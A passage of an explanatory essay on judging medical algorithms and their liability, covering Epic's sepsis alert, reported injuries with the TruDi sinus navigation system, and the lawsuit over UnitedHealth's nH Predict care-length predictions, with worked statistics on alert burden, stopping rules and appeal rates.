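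The new version is clearly better, but even the best of the four sites would have had nearly three false alerts for every true one. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

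The number of false alerts also depends on how researchers count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran an untuned copy of version 2 silently at three hospitals in the Boston area. They found six false alerts for each true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, by its highest score, and 24 when they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. Muting the software for eight hours after each alert, a common way to reduce the burden, lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53. The researchers think that muting after early false alerts suppressed later useful ones.

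### Whether patients do better with the alert

These accuracy figures don't show whether patients are better off with the alert on. Yasir Tarabichi, a doctor at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland, raised this objection to the 2021 study in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, arguing that what matters is whether a physician does better with the model than without it.

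Tarabichi and his colleagues had tested this in a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. Clinicians saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the software recorded but did not display them for another 313. The first group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the second, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The differences in hospital deaths and length of stay were not statistically significant, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe.

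This trial is the best evidence for version 1, and it shows that a model with poor accuracy can still speed up treatment. But it was small and took place in one emergency department, where the alerts also went to pharmacists. Clinicians may also have been slower to treat septic patients whose alerts the software withheld, because they expected an alert for such patients. If so, the real benefit was smaller than the trial found.

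A later study reported much larger effects. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared one health system before and after it showed clinicians the scores from Epic's model. Hospital mortality was 1.21%, a third lower than the 1.82% the researchers would have expected without the model. Sepsis is present in about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert alone would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to produce this reduction. Other changes between the two periods probably explain part of the difference.

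Hospitals can also replace Epic's model with a simpler alert. In a trial at five Saudi hospitals, researchers introduced, ward by ward, an alert based on the quick SOFA rule, which considers only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert than without screening, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). Epic's model is not clearly better than such rules. EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a study in which Epic's model was more accurate than three older rules at high thresholds, but slower and more likely to miss cases. The Saudi and Cleveland trials each compared an alert with no alert, so they do not show which alert is better for patients.

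The choice of comparator therefore changes over time. In 2021 a hospital could say that version 1 was better than nothing. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations had moved to version 2, but more than 100 still used the original. *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a rival sepsis tool in May 2026. A hospital that still runs version 1 now has to explain why it prefers it to these alternatives, not just to having no alert.

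### The case for keeping a weak alert

An inaccurate alert can still be worth having, but it has to find some patients whom the staff would otherwise treat too late, without creating too great a burden. In the Michigan data, 660 of the 843 correctly flagged patients received timely antibiotics anyway. In its reply, Epic pointed to the 183 who did not.

Staff would have to check about 38 alerts to find one of these 183 patients. If each check takes ten minutes and staff check each flagged patient once, that is a little over six hours of work. Few hospitals would think that too much for a condition that often kills. On this view, the 1,709 missed patients don't count against using the software, since they would have received the same care without it.

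### The case against it

That last assumption is the weak point, because it holds only if staff treat patients without alerts exactly as they would without the software. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this, and a busy nurse may well spend less time on patients the software has not flagged. If 183 of the 1,709 missed patients (about 11%) would have been treated on time without the software but were treated late because there was no alert, as many patients would lose timely treatment as could gain it.

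False alerts also do harm. Some of the 6,128 patients might receive antibiotics they do not need, which can cause allergic reactions and gut infections. Checking false alerts leaves staff less time for other patients. Staff who find that seven alerts in eight are wrong also tend to respond more slowly to later ones, an effect known as *alert fatigue*, and the 183 patients benefit only if someone still responds.

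Which case is stronger depends on what the alert is compared with. If nurses continue to screen everybody, the software can supplement their screening. If the hospital cut back its screening rounds when it installed the software, an alert with a sensitivity of 33% probably finds fewer patients than those rounds did.

### What a hospital would have to measure

The first step is to test the model locally, because its accuracy varies so much between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital can run the model without showing clinicians its alerts and calculate its sensitivity and positive predictive value, counting only alerts that come before clinicians order tests or treatment.

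The hospital then needs to know how much sooner septic patients with alerts receive antibiotics, and whether treatment for septic patients without alerts has become slower since the software arrived. It should also record how many patients without sepsis receive antibiotics, how long the checks take, and whether staff still answer alerts after six months.

The best trial design would switch the alerts on in some randomly chosen wards and leave them off in others. Randomising individual patients, as MetroHealth did, cannot easily detect false reassurance, because the same staff treat both groups. Randomising whole wards would let the hospital compare all septic patients, flagged or not, between wards with alerts and wards without.

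An effect on deaths would be much harder to detect than an effect on delays. Suppose the alert reduces the death rate among septic patients from 10% to 9%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 13,500 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one that randomised wards would need more. At Michigan's rate of about 2,900 cases a year, even the smaller trial would take over nine years. One hospital can therefore reasonably judge the alert by the time to treatment, but only a group of hospitals could find out whether it saves lives.

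### Following a wrong alert and ignoring a right one

While the alert stays on, a clinician can get into trouble by treating a patient who does not have sepsis and who then reacts badly to the drug, or by dismissing an alert for a patient who has sepsis and then dies.

An alert that is right one time in eight is a good reason to examine a patient but a poor reason, on its own, to treat one. A doctor who examines the patient has a strong defence even if her diagnosis proves wrong, whether she finds signs of infection and prescribes antibiotics or finds none and records why she disagreed with the alert. A doctor who closes the alert without examining the patient is in a much weaker position. She can argue that seven in eight alerts are false, but a check takes minutes, and a 12% chance of sepsis is high enough to justify it. Her defence is stronger, and the hospital's weaker, if the hospital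 sent more alerts than anyone could answer.

Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), English courts applying the *Bolam* test can reject professional opinion that has no logical basis. They also expect a clinician who departs from an established protocol to explain why. A hospital that orders staff to respond to every alert therefore makes ignoring one legally riskier, however inaccurate the alerts are.

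### Whether a better machine would have to be obeyed

Version 1 was no better than the clinicians, so nobody could claim that the clinicians had a duty to defer to it. The question is harder for systems that outperform doctors, as some already do. Some legal scholars expect malpractice law to require the use of a machine once it is demonstrably better at a diagnosis. Berz, a legal researcher at Oxford, argues that statistical superiority alone does not create a duty to use or follow a system.

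Berz argues that negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. A doctor who sees only a system's average accuracy doesn't know how likely it is to be wrong about a particular patient, who may differ from the patients in the training data. The doctor also doesn't know how much better or worse the decision would be if she followed the system. In Berz's view, regulatory approval doesn't make up for this missing information, because the standards for AI are less developed than those for drugs. She argues that a duty arises only when an institution has validated and endorsed the system and doctors have enough information about the system and its individual outputs to make an informed judgment.

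One objection is that doctors routinely prescribe drugs because trials show that most patients benefit, without knowing how that evidence applies to a particular patient. If a system has reduced deaths in good trials, a doctor who overrules it without a specific reason seems to risk the patient's life. Berz's condition of institutional validation partly answers this objection, since a hospital could examine the trials and adopt the system. The requirement that individual outputs be interpretable is harder to defend if an opaque system saves more patients than an interpretable one.

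Her account suits the sepsis alert because it places much of the burden on the hospital and the provider. Economic theory partly supports this. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make an algorithm and a user who decides how much effort to put into her own judgment. If the user knows the algorithm's true accuracy, it is best to make her fully liable, because the price she pays for the algorithm will reflect the cost of errors. If she overestimates its accuracy, the manufacturer can profit from her mistake, and shifting some liability to the manufacturer can improve the outcome. Hospitals that believed Epic's figures may have been in that position.

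### How jurors might judge the doctor

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, and they may not reason as legal scholars do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In their study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. They then judged whether the physician should be liable.

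Physicians who accepted the system's advice to provide standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it, but rejecting advice to provide non-standard care gave physicians no similar protection. The participants read short scenarios alone, without expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ.

A sepsis alert usually prompts standard care, such as blood tests and early antibiotics. If real jurors think like these participants, a doctor is legally safer following the alert than overruling it, even when she has good medical reasons to overrule it. Fear of a lawsuit could lead her to give antibiotics to some of the seven in eight flagged patients who do not have sepsis.

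## A surgical navigation system and a rise in injury reports

The Michigan researchers could calculate how often the sepsis alert failed because they knew how many patients it had monitored. With many medical devices, the first sign of trouble is a series of accident reports, and nobody outside the company knows how many operations went well. This was true of the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons inside the sinuses. Reports of malfunctions and injuries rose steeply after its provider added machine learning in 2021, but the reports do not show whether the machine learning was at fault.

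### What the surgeon sees on the screen

The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. A sinus surgeon often works through the nostrils with a thin camera, which cannot show what is behind bone. A navigation system shows the surgeon where the instrument is on a scan of the patient's head.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020. According to the summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The software uses the current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second and shows it as an icon on a scan taken before the operation. Staff first line up the scan with the patient's head, and a tracker on the forehead corrects for movement. In simulated operations, the displayed position was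 off by about a millimetre.

TruDi went on sale in 2018, and its provider added machine learning in September 2021. In a press release, Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, described two new features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument gets close to them. TruPath calculates the shortest path that does not cross bone.

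A navigation system can therefore mislead a surgeon by showing her instrument in the wrong place or by mislabelling an artery. As Acclarent described them, the machine-learning features affect the labels and the route, while the magnetic tracking locates the instrument's tip. Version 3, which the FDA cleared in July 2023, uses the same tracking method, according to the summary that Innolitics republished.

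### The reports before and after the change

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the reports that the FDA received before and after machine learning was added to the system. In about three years without machine learning, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. The FDA has not confirmed these reports.

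Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. That sounds more like a tracking error than a labelling error, though a surgeon whose instrument ends up in the wrong place may not know which kind of error was responsible.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause, as the FDA also cautions. But outsiders would struggle to find evidence of a link without the companies' technical records, so its absence does little to show that the system is safe.

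### Whether the recalled faults involved the AI

The recall that best fits the reports began in September 2023. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), software version 2.3.1 could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. The fault affected only certain curettes, so it probably lay in how the software handled them, since a mislabelled scan would presumably affect any instrument. The short record does not rule out an indirect connection with the machine learning.

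TruDi parts have been recalled at least four other times, as recorded in RegDataLab's copies of FDA data: *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

| Recall began | Affected product | Units | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Poor calibration; wrong tip orientation on screen |
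| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Poor calibration; location may be inaccurate |
| September 2023 | Software 2.3.1 with certain curettes | 141 | Tip shown in the wrong place |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Poor calibration; tip may appear in the wrong place |
| October 2025 | Instrument adapters | 1,198 | Location may be inaccurate with some patient trackers |

None of these records mentions AI, and the 2019 recall shows that TruDi had location errors before it had machine learning. The November 2021 recall is another plausible explanation for some of the later reports. It began six weeks after the AI launch and listed damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. The lot numbers suggest that the recalled instruments were made between March 2019 and July 2021.

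Unlike a rising count of reports, the 2023 recall notice gave surgeons something specific to do. They were asked to stop using the affected curettes with TruDi until their hospital had installed version 2.3.2, but could keep using other instruments with it. A surgeon who ignored the notice would have a weak defence, because it was so easy to follow.

### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. In June 2022 the surgeon Marc Dean inflated a small balloon in Erin Ralph's sinus to widen its opening. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misled him about where his instruments were, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the resulting clot caused a stroke. Doctors removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had a stroke the same day Dean performed a similar operation on her in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI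 in TruDi as "a marketing tool", aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and went ahead despite Dean's warnings of unresolved problems.

Reuters could not verify these allegations or establish whether Dean gave the warning. Dean had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, and his lawyer said he could not comment. Both patients had the same surgeon, but that does not settle the cause, because he may have used TruDi far more often than most surgeons. The fault behind the curette recall does not obviously explain either stroke, because both operations were balloon procedures and took place before the recall.

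Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. The 2020 clearance summary does list Biosense Webster as the manufacturer. But a distributor can pass on complaints and stop supplying a product.

Before she sued, Ralph asked a Texas court to let her lawyers question an Acclarent representative so that she could find out whether the surgeon, the nerve-monitoring company or the navigation system was at fault. Her lawyer said that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the nerve-monitoring equipment had seemed to work. The trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the decision two weeks before her deadline to sue. Walker (2024) wrote for the court in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company outweighed the burden.

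That ruling concerned only evidence-gathering before a lawsuit, not whether TruDi was defective. Ralph sued anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) cites her January 2025 motion asking the court to make Dean, who was not a party to the case, hand over evidence. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026.

### Reading reports without the number of operations

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, so reports became roughly nine times as frequent. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large increase. But the number of reports depends on three things:

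reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

Each of these invented combinations produces a ninefold rise:

| Explanation | Operations | Problems per operation | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use | × 9 | × 1 | × 1 |
| More use and readier reporting | × 4.5 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Some of everything | × 3 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| A new fault | × 1 | × 9 | × 1 |

Each patient's risk of a problem is the same as before in the top two rows, but nine times as high as before in the bottom row. Telling these cases apart requires the number of operations in each period, which neither Reuters nor the FDA records provide.

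Use of TruDi probably grew. TruDi was new in 2018, and hospitals postponed many non-urgent operations during the pandemic, which fell within the earlier period. The instruments recalled in March 2019 had gone to six states and those recalled in November 2021 had gone to 39, although each recall covered only particular batches.

Reporting probably changed too. Hospitals were asked in the 2023 recall notice to report any problems with the system and the curette. Publicity about a new technology may also lead surgeons to blame it for errors they would once have blamed on themselves, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Even if there was a real new fault, it may not have been in the machine learning, as the recalls show.

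The injuries alone are weaker evidence than the full count of reports. If use and reporting had stayed the same and the system had become no more dangerous, the chance that at least ten of the eleven injuries fell in the later four years would be about 2%. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often in those years, the chance rises to about one in three. Tripled use could therefore explain the injuries, but it would lead to only about 32 reports in total, not 100.

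Someone also has to examine the incidents behind the reports. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. That is the company's own judgment, but it shows how far the number of reports can differ from the number of failures.

For TruDi, an investigator could compare injuries per operation between software versions, or between hospitals that installed the update at different times. She could also check the saved scans from an injured patient's operation to see whether the software had labelled the artery correctly. The scan check may be impossible for older cases, because version 2 had no function for archiving patient data.

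### Expected harm during an investigation

An investigation takes months, and surgeons have to decide what to use in the meantime. The figures in the following example are all invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new version of a navigation system adds one serious injury per 500 operations, and a 70% chance that it adds none. One hospital expects to perform 150 operations before the investigation ends. Its expected number of extra injuries is

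0.3 × 150/500 = 0.09

If surgeons across the country perform 20,000 operations in that time, the expected number of extra injuries is 0.3 × 20,000/500 = 12. This is an average of two possible outcomes, about 40 extra injuries if the fault is real and none if it is not.

As with the sepsis alert, the answer depends on what would be used instead. Suppose that operating without any navigation adds three serious injuries per 2,000 operations. If that is the only alternative, a pause would add 0.225 injuries at the hospital and 30 nationally, more than the 0.09 and 12 expected from continuing to use the new version. Surgeons should then keep using it unless the chance of a fault rises above 75%.

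The answer changes if the hospital can reinstall an older version, because surgeons then keep their navigation and lose only the new features. If the older version is no more dangerous than the new one would be without the fault, pausing the new version adds no injuries, and a 30% chance of a fault is ample reason to do so. The hospital should still check whether the older version lacks later corrections. Hospitals can also pause with little harm by postponing the many sinus operations that can wait a few weeks.

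Surgeons used TruDi for about three years before it had machine learning, so they could manage without the new features. If a hospital could turn those features off, or go back to a safe earlier version, it could justify doing so without proof that the AI had injured anyone.

### Why the provider may have to act first

The burden of a pause grows with the number of operations, as expected injuries do, so the comparison comes out the same for one hospital, with 0.09 expected injuries, as for the whole country, with twelve. The provider's larger scale matters when a precaution has a fixed cost. Suppose that testing the new software against the old on model heads costs $200,000, and that a serious injury does $1 million of harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, a hospital could reasonably decline to pay for the test, which would prevent at most $90,000 in expected harm there, but the provider could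 not, because it could prevent up to $12 million in expected harm nationally.

The provider also learns faster than a single hospital because it can combine the records of every hospital. Suppose one operation in 1,000 normally causes a serious injury, so the fault would raise the rate to three in 1,000. Even with the fault, a hospital would have about a 64% chance of completing its 150 operations without a serious injury. If it did so, its estimate of the chance of a fault would fall only from 30% to 24%.

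Only the provider can correct the software or withdraw it everywhere at once. It also has the best evidence, but it would lose money and reputation by acting, so it has a motive to wait. A regulator could step in, but current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that assesses such devices left in early 2025.

The surgeon still has to take the precautions available to her. She can touch her instrument to a landmark she can see through the camera and check that the icon appears in the same place on the scan. This takes seconds and could reveal a badly calibrated instrument, though not a mislabelled artery hidden behind bone. To catch that, she would have to compare the labels with the scan before the operation. Version 3 lets surgeons correct the labels by hand.

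### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Clinical trial researchers face a similar problem because they may see signs of harm before they have proof. So before a trial begins, they set *stopping rules* that specify when to review the accumulating results and how strong the evidence must be to end the trial early. In large trials, a committee independent of the sponsor usually reviews the results. It can stop the trial because the treatment is harming patients, because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong, or because the trial is unlikely to find anything.

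Setting the rule in advance makes it harder for a sponsor to explain away bad results or to stop at a flattering moment. It also prevents a statistical mistake. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who compares two equally good treatments has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. If she tests again each time more data arrive, she has more chances to be fooled. Peter Armitage and his colleagues calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969):

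| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

If she went on testing for ever, she would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Trial designers compensate by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Under a scheme that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five looks stops at the first only if chance would produce such an extreme result about five times in a million. By the last look, that threshold has risen to about 4%, close to the ordinary standard. The scheme keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because more patients are injured while they wait for certainty.

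### A stopping rule for a system already in use

Reuters reports that FDA rules do not require makers to test most AI devices on patients, and the FDA cleared version 3 of TruDi without clinical data. A provider can still set a stopping rule before it releases an update. The rule matters most in the first year, because researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, according to Reuters.

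In the invented example, a serious injury is three times as likely if the fault exists, so each injury triples the odds of a fault. Each operation without an injury reduces the odds by about 0.2%, and about 550 such operations cancel out one injury. After *n* operations and *k* injuries, the odds are

3/7 × 3^*k* × 0.998^(*n* − *k*)

The 3/7 is the original 30% chance expressed as odds. If the only alternative is to operate without navigation, surgeons should stop using the system when the chance of a fault passes 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The evidence therefore has to multiply the original odds by seven, and two injuries in the first 125 operations would be enough.

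The provider can check this rule after every operation without the growing risk of false alarms that comes with repeated significance tests. If the system is sound, the chance that the evidence will multiply the odds by seven is at most one in seven, however long the monitoring lasts. If the fault is real, surgeons will reach the threshold after roughly 1,800 operations on average. That would take less than a tenth of the investigation period nationally, but about twelve investigation periods at the single hospital. If an older version is available, the threshold should be much lower, because a false alarm would then do little harm.

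Some of a trial's protections do not carry over to a system already in use. A trial assigns treatments at random, so the groups should be alike, but surgeons may use an updated system on harder cases than before. The provider could reduce this problem by releasing the update to randomly chosen hospitals first. A rule set after the reports arrive is also less trustworthy, because people choose what to examine partly based on what they have already seen. The FDA's list of AI devices has 1,357 entries, and anyone who searches them all for jumps in injuries will find some that arose by chance.

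The rule also fails if injuries go unreported or nobody counts the operations. Navigation software could automatically log each operation and the software version used, so a provider could easily collect the operation count missing from the TruDi reports.

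## An insurer's care predictions and denials reversed on appeal

The reports about TruDi did not include a count of operations, and the best-known evidence in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, has a similar gap. The plaintiffs claim that patients who appeal the insurer's denials of care win about 90% of the time. Even if that figure is correct, it leaves out everyone who did not appeal. It therefore does not show the error rate of nH Predict, software that predicts how long a patient will need care, although many people have read it that way.

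### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides their benefits. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps more money when it pays for less care.

*Post-acute care* is the care patients receive after a hospital stay, often in a skilled nursing facility with daily nursing or physiotherapy. Medicare pays for a stay there only while the patient needs that level of care, so someone has to decide when the need ends.

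nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth adds that it estimates how much function patients will regain and what help they will need at home.

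A family can use a predicted discharge date to arrange home care and order a walking frame. But the prediction is based on similar patients, and if it gives their typical stay, about half of them needed longer. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on the predicted day would therefore cut off many patients too early, even if the predictions were accurate on average.

### Gene Lokken's stay and the company's account

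In May 2022 Gene Lokken, 91, fell at home and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then ended his coverage. According to the complaint, his physiotherapist's notes still recorded weakness, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The lawsuit is named after him, but his appeals failed, so his case is not one of the reversals it is known for.

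His estate and other patients or their families allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict's predictions override the judgment of patients' doctors, and that it disciplined or fired staff who didn't follow them.

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, physicians who, by the company's account, review each patient's records and decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the predictions to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies for care.

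On the company's account, the software affects when staff review whether a patient still needs care, but not what the physician decides. The review date could still matter a good deal. If a prediction moves a review from day 20 to day 14, the insurer gets an earlier chance to end coverage, even if the physician never sees the prediction. The physician may still decide correctly, since a patient who has recovered by day 14 does not need six more days.

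### What the court has and has not decided

Patients can appeal a denial to an independent review organisation, then to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had finished this process, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let them sue anyway. He relied partly on allegations that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins, and that it pays the few claims that get far in the appeals process so that none reaches the end. At that stage of the case, he had to assume these allegations were true.

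Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subject. One of the five, for insurance bad faith, would have required the court to decide whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict to deny care. He held that federal law already governs how insurers make coverage decisions, so a state-law claim could not raise that issue.

The surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs allege that software made them instead. UnitedHealth could therefore win by proving that physicians made every denial, even if it used the predictions carelessly in other ways. If software made the denials, UnitedHealth could lose even if the software was more accurate than the physicians.

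In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence including documents analysing nH Predict, documents about the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth and the work of its internal AI review board, and performance and disciplinary records for post-acute care staff (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. Elkins postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

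She also cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to examine the records, but naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when its software arrived, so the increase cannot show whether the staff or the software caused it.

UnitedHealth Group admits few of the disputed facts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

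| Matter | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's position | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of nH Predict | Replaces doctors' judgment | Guides care planning; only physicians deny care | Undecided |
| Staff targets | Stays within 1% of the prediction | Denied | Undecided |
| Reversals | Over 90% of denials | Denied as a general figure; some individual reversals admitted | Undecided |
| New denials after successful appeals | Company policy | Denied | Assumed true only to let the case proceed |
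| Breach of promise that staff and physicians decide | Yes | Denied | Claim can proceed |

The company's own dates give some support to the allegation about new denials. The company states that the plaintiff Frank Perry received notice on 10 May 2023 that his coverage would end, and that a reviewer overturned the decision on 13 May. He then lost two appeals against another notice, dated 15 May, only two days after that reversal. One patient's case does not establish a policy, and the second notice may have been right.

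The answer also includes the defence that UnitedHealth acted reasonably and in good faith. UnitedHealth filed the answer after a hearing on 1 September, at which Elkins allowed the company to amend its earlier reply, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The company wanted to add what the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) calls a "filed-rate" defence. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. UnitedHealth Group's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) points out that regulators must approve the plans' rates, and courts are generally reluctant to award damages that would in effect change an approved price. The filed-rate defence could therefore defeat the overpayment claim without any ruling on how the company used nH Predict.

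A trial is at least a year away. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Elkins has since asked both sides to propose later deadlines.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

In their complaint, the plaintiffs say nH Predict has "a 90% error rate". They base this on a claim that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which they make "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. They cite no source. UnitedHealth replies that the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than its own plans.

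As the story spread, people conflated the two percentages. BenefitsPRO (2023), a trade publication, reported the reversals as support for the alleged error rate. When posts about an AI with a 90% error rate circulated again in September 2026, Potter (2026) reminded readers in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the case was almost three years old.

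Suppose that an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them, and reviewers correctly reverse 18. If every other denial was right, only 18 were wrong. If every other denial was wrong, 9,998 were. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, depending on who appeals. Each row below produces the same 20 appeals and 18 reversals:

| Wrong denials among 10,000 | Share of wrongly denied patients who appeal | Share of rightly denied patients who appeal |
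|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 9,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The error rate is 90% only in the bottom row, where patients with bad cases appeal as readily as patients with good ones. That seems unlikely, because a patient who plainly still needs care has more reason to appeal and is more likely to find a doctor to support her. But the frailest patients may be the least able to appeal.

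A reversal also does not prove that the denial was wrong when the insurer made it. The reviewer may have seen records that the insurer lacked, or the insurer may have conceded because the sum was too small to contest. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually concedes appeals before a judge to stop cases from going further. If they are right, some of those reversals result from legal tactics and are weak evidence of the quality of the original decision.

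Even when a denial is wrong, the software's prediction may have been correct and the physician may have made the mistake. The software can also err by predicting too long a stay, which nobody would appeal.

### The wrong figure for how many patients appeal

The complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Its footnote cites a study of plans that people buy for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Those plans mostly cover people under 65, and the study did not examine Medicare Advantage. Healthcare Dive, another trade publication, repeated the figure in its report on the lawsuit without mentioning that it came from marketplace plans.

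KFF found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of advance approval, and that the insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. That appeal rate is nearly sixty times the one in the complaint, but it covers every insurer and all kinds of care, so the rate for UnitedHealth's nursing stays could be quite different.

Better figures narrow the range only slightly. If every reversal was correct, between 10% and 98% of the denials were wrong. KFF's finding also weakens the inference about nH Predict, because high reversal rates are common across the market, where many decisions don't involve that software.

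### What an audit of 100 denials would reveal

An insurer can get much better evidence by choosing denials at random, including those that nobody appealed, and having independent clinicians review the records. For a sample of *n* denials, of which a share *p* turn out to be wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when half of the denials are wrong. For a sample of 100, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about ten percentage points. If the auditors judged 30 of the 100 to be wrong, the insurer could estimate that between 21% and 39% of all its denials were wrong, or 2,100 to 3,900 out of 10,000. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below about 3%. The margin would be nearly the same if the insurer had issued a million denials.

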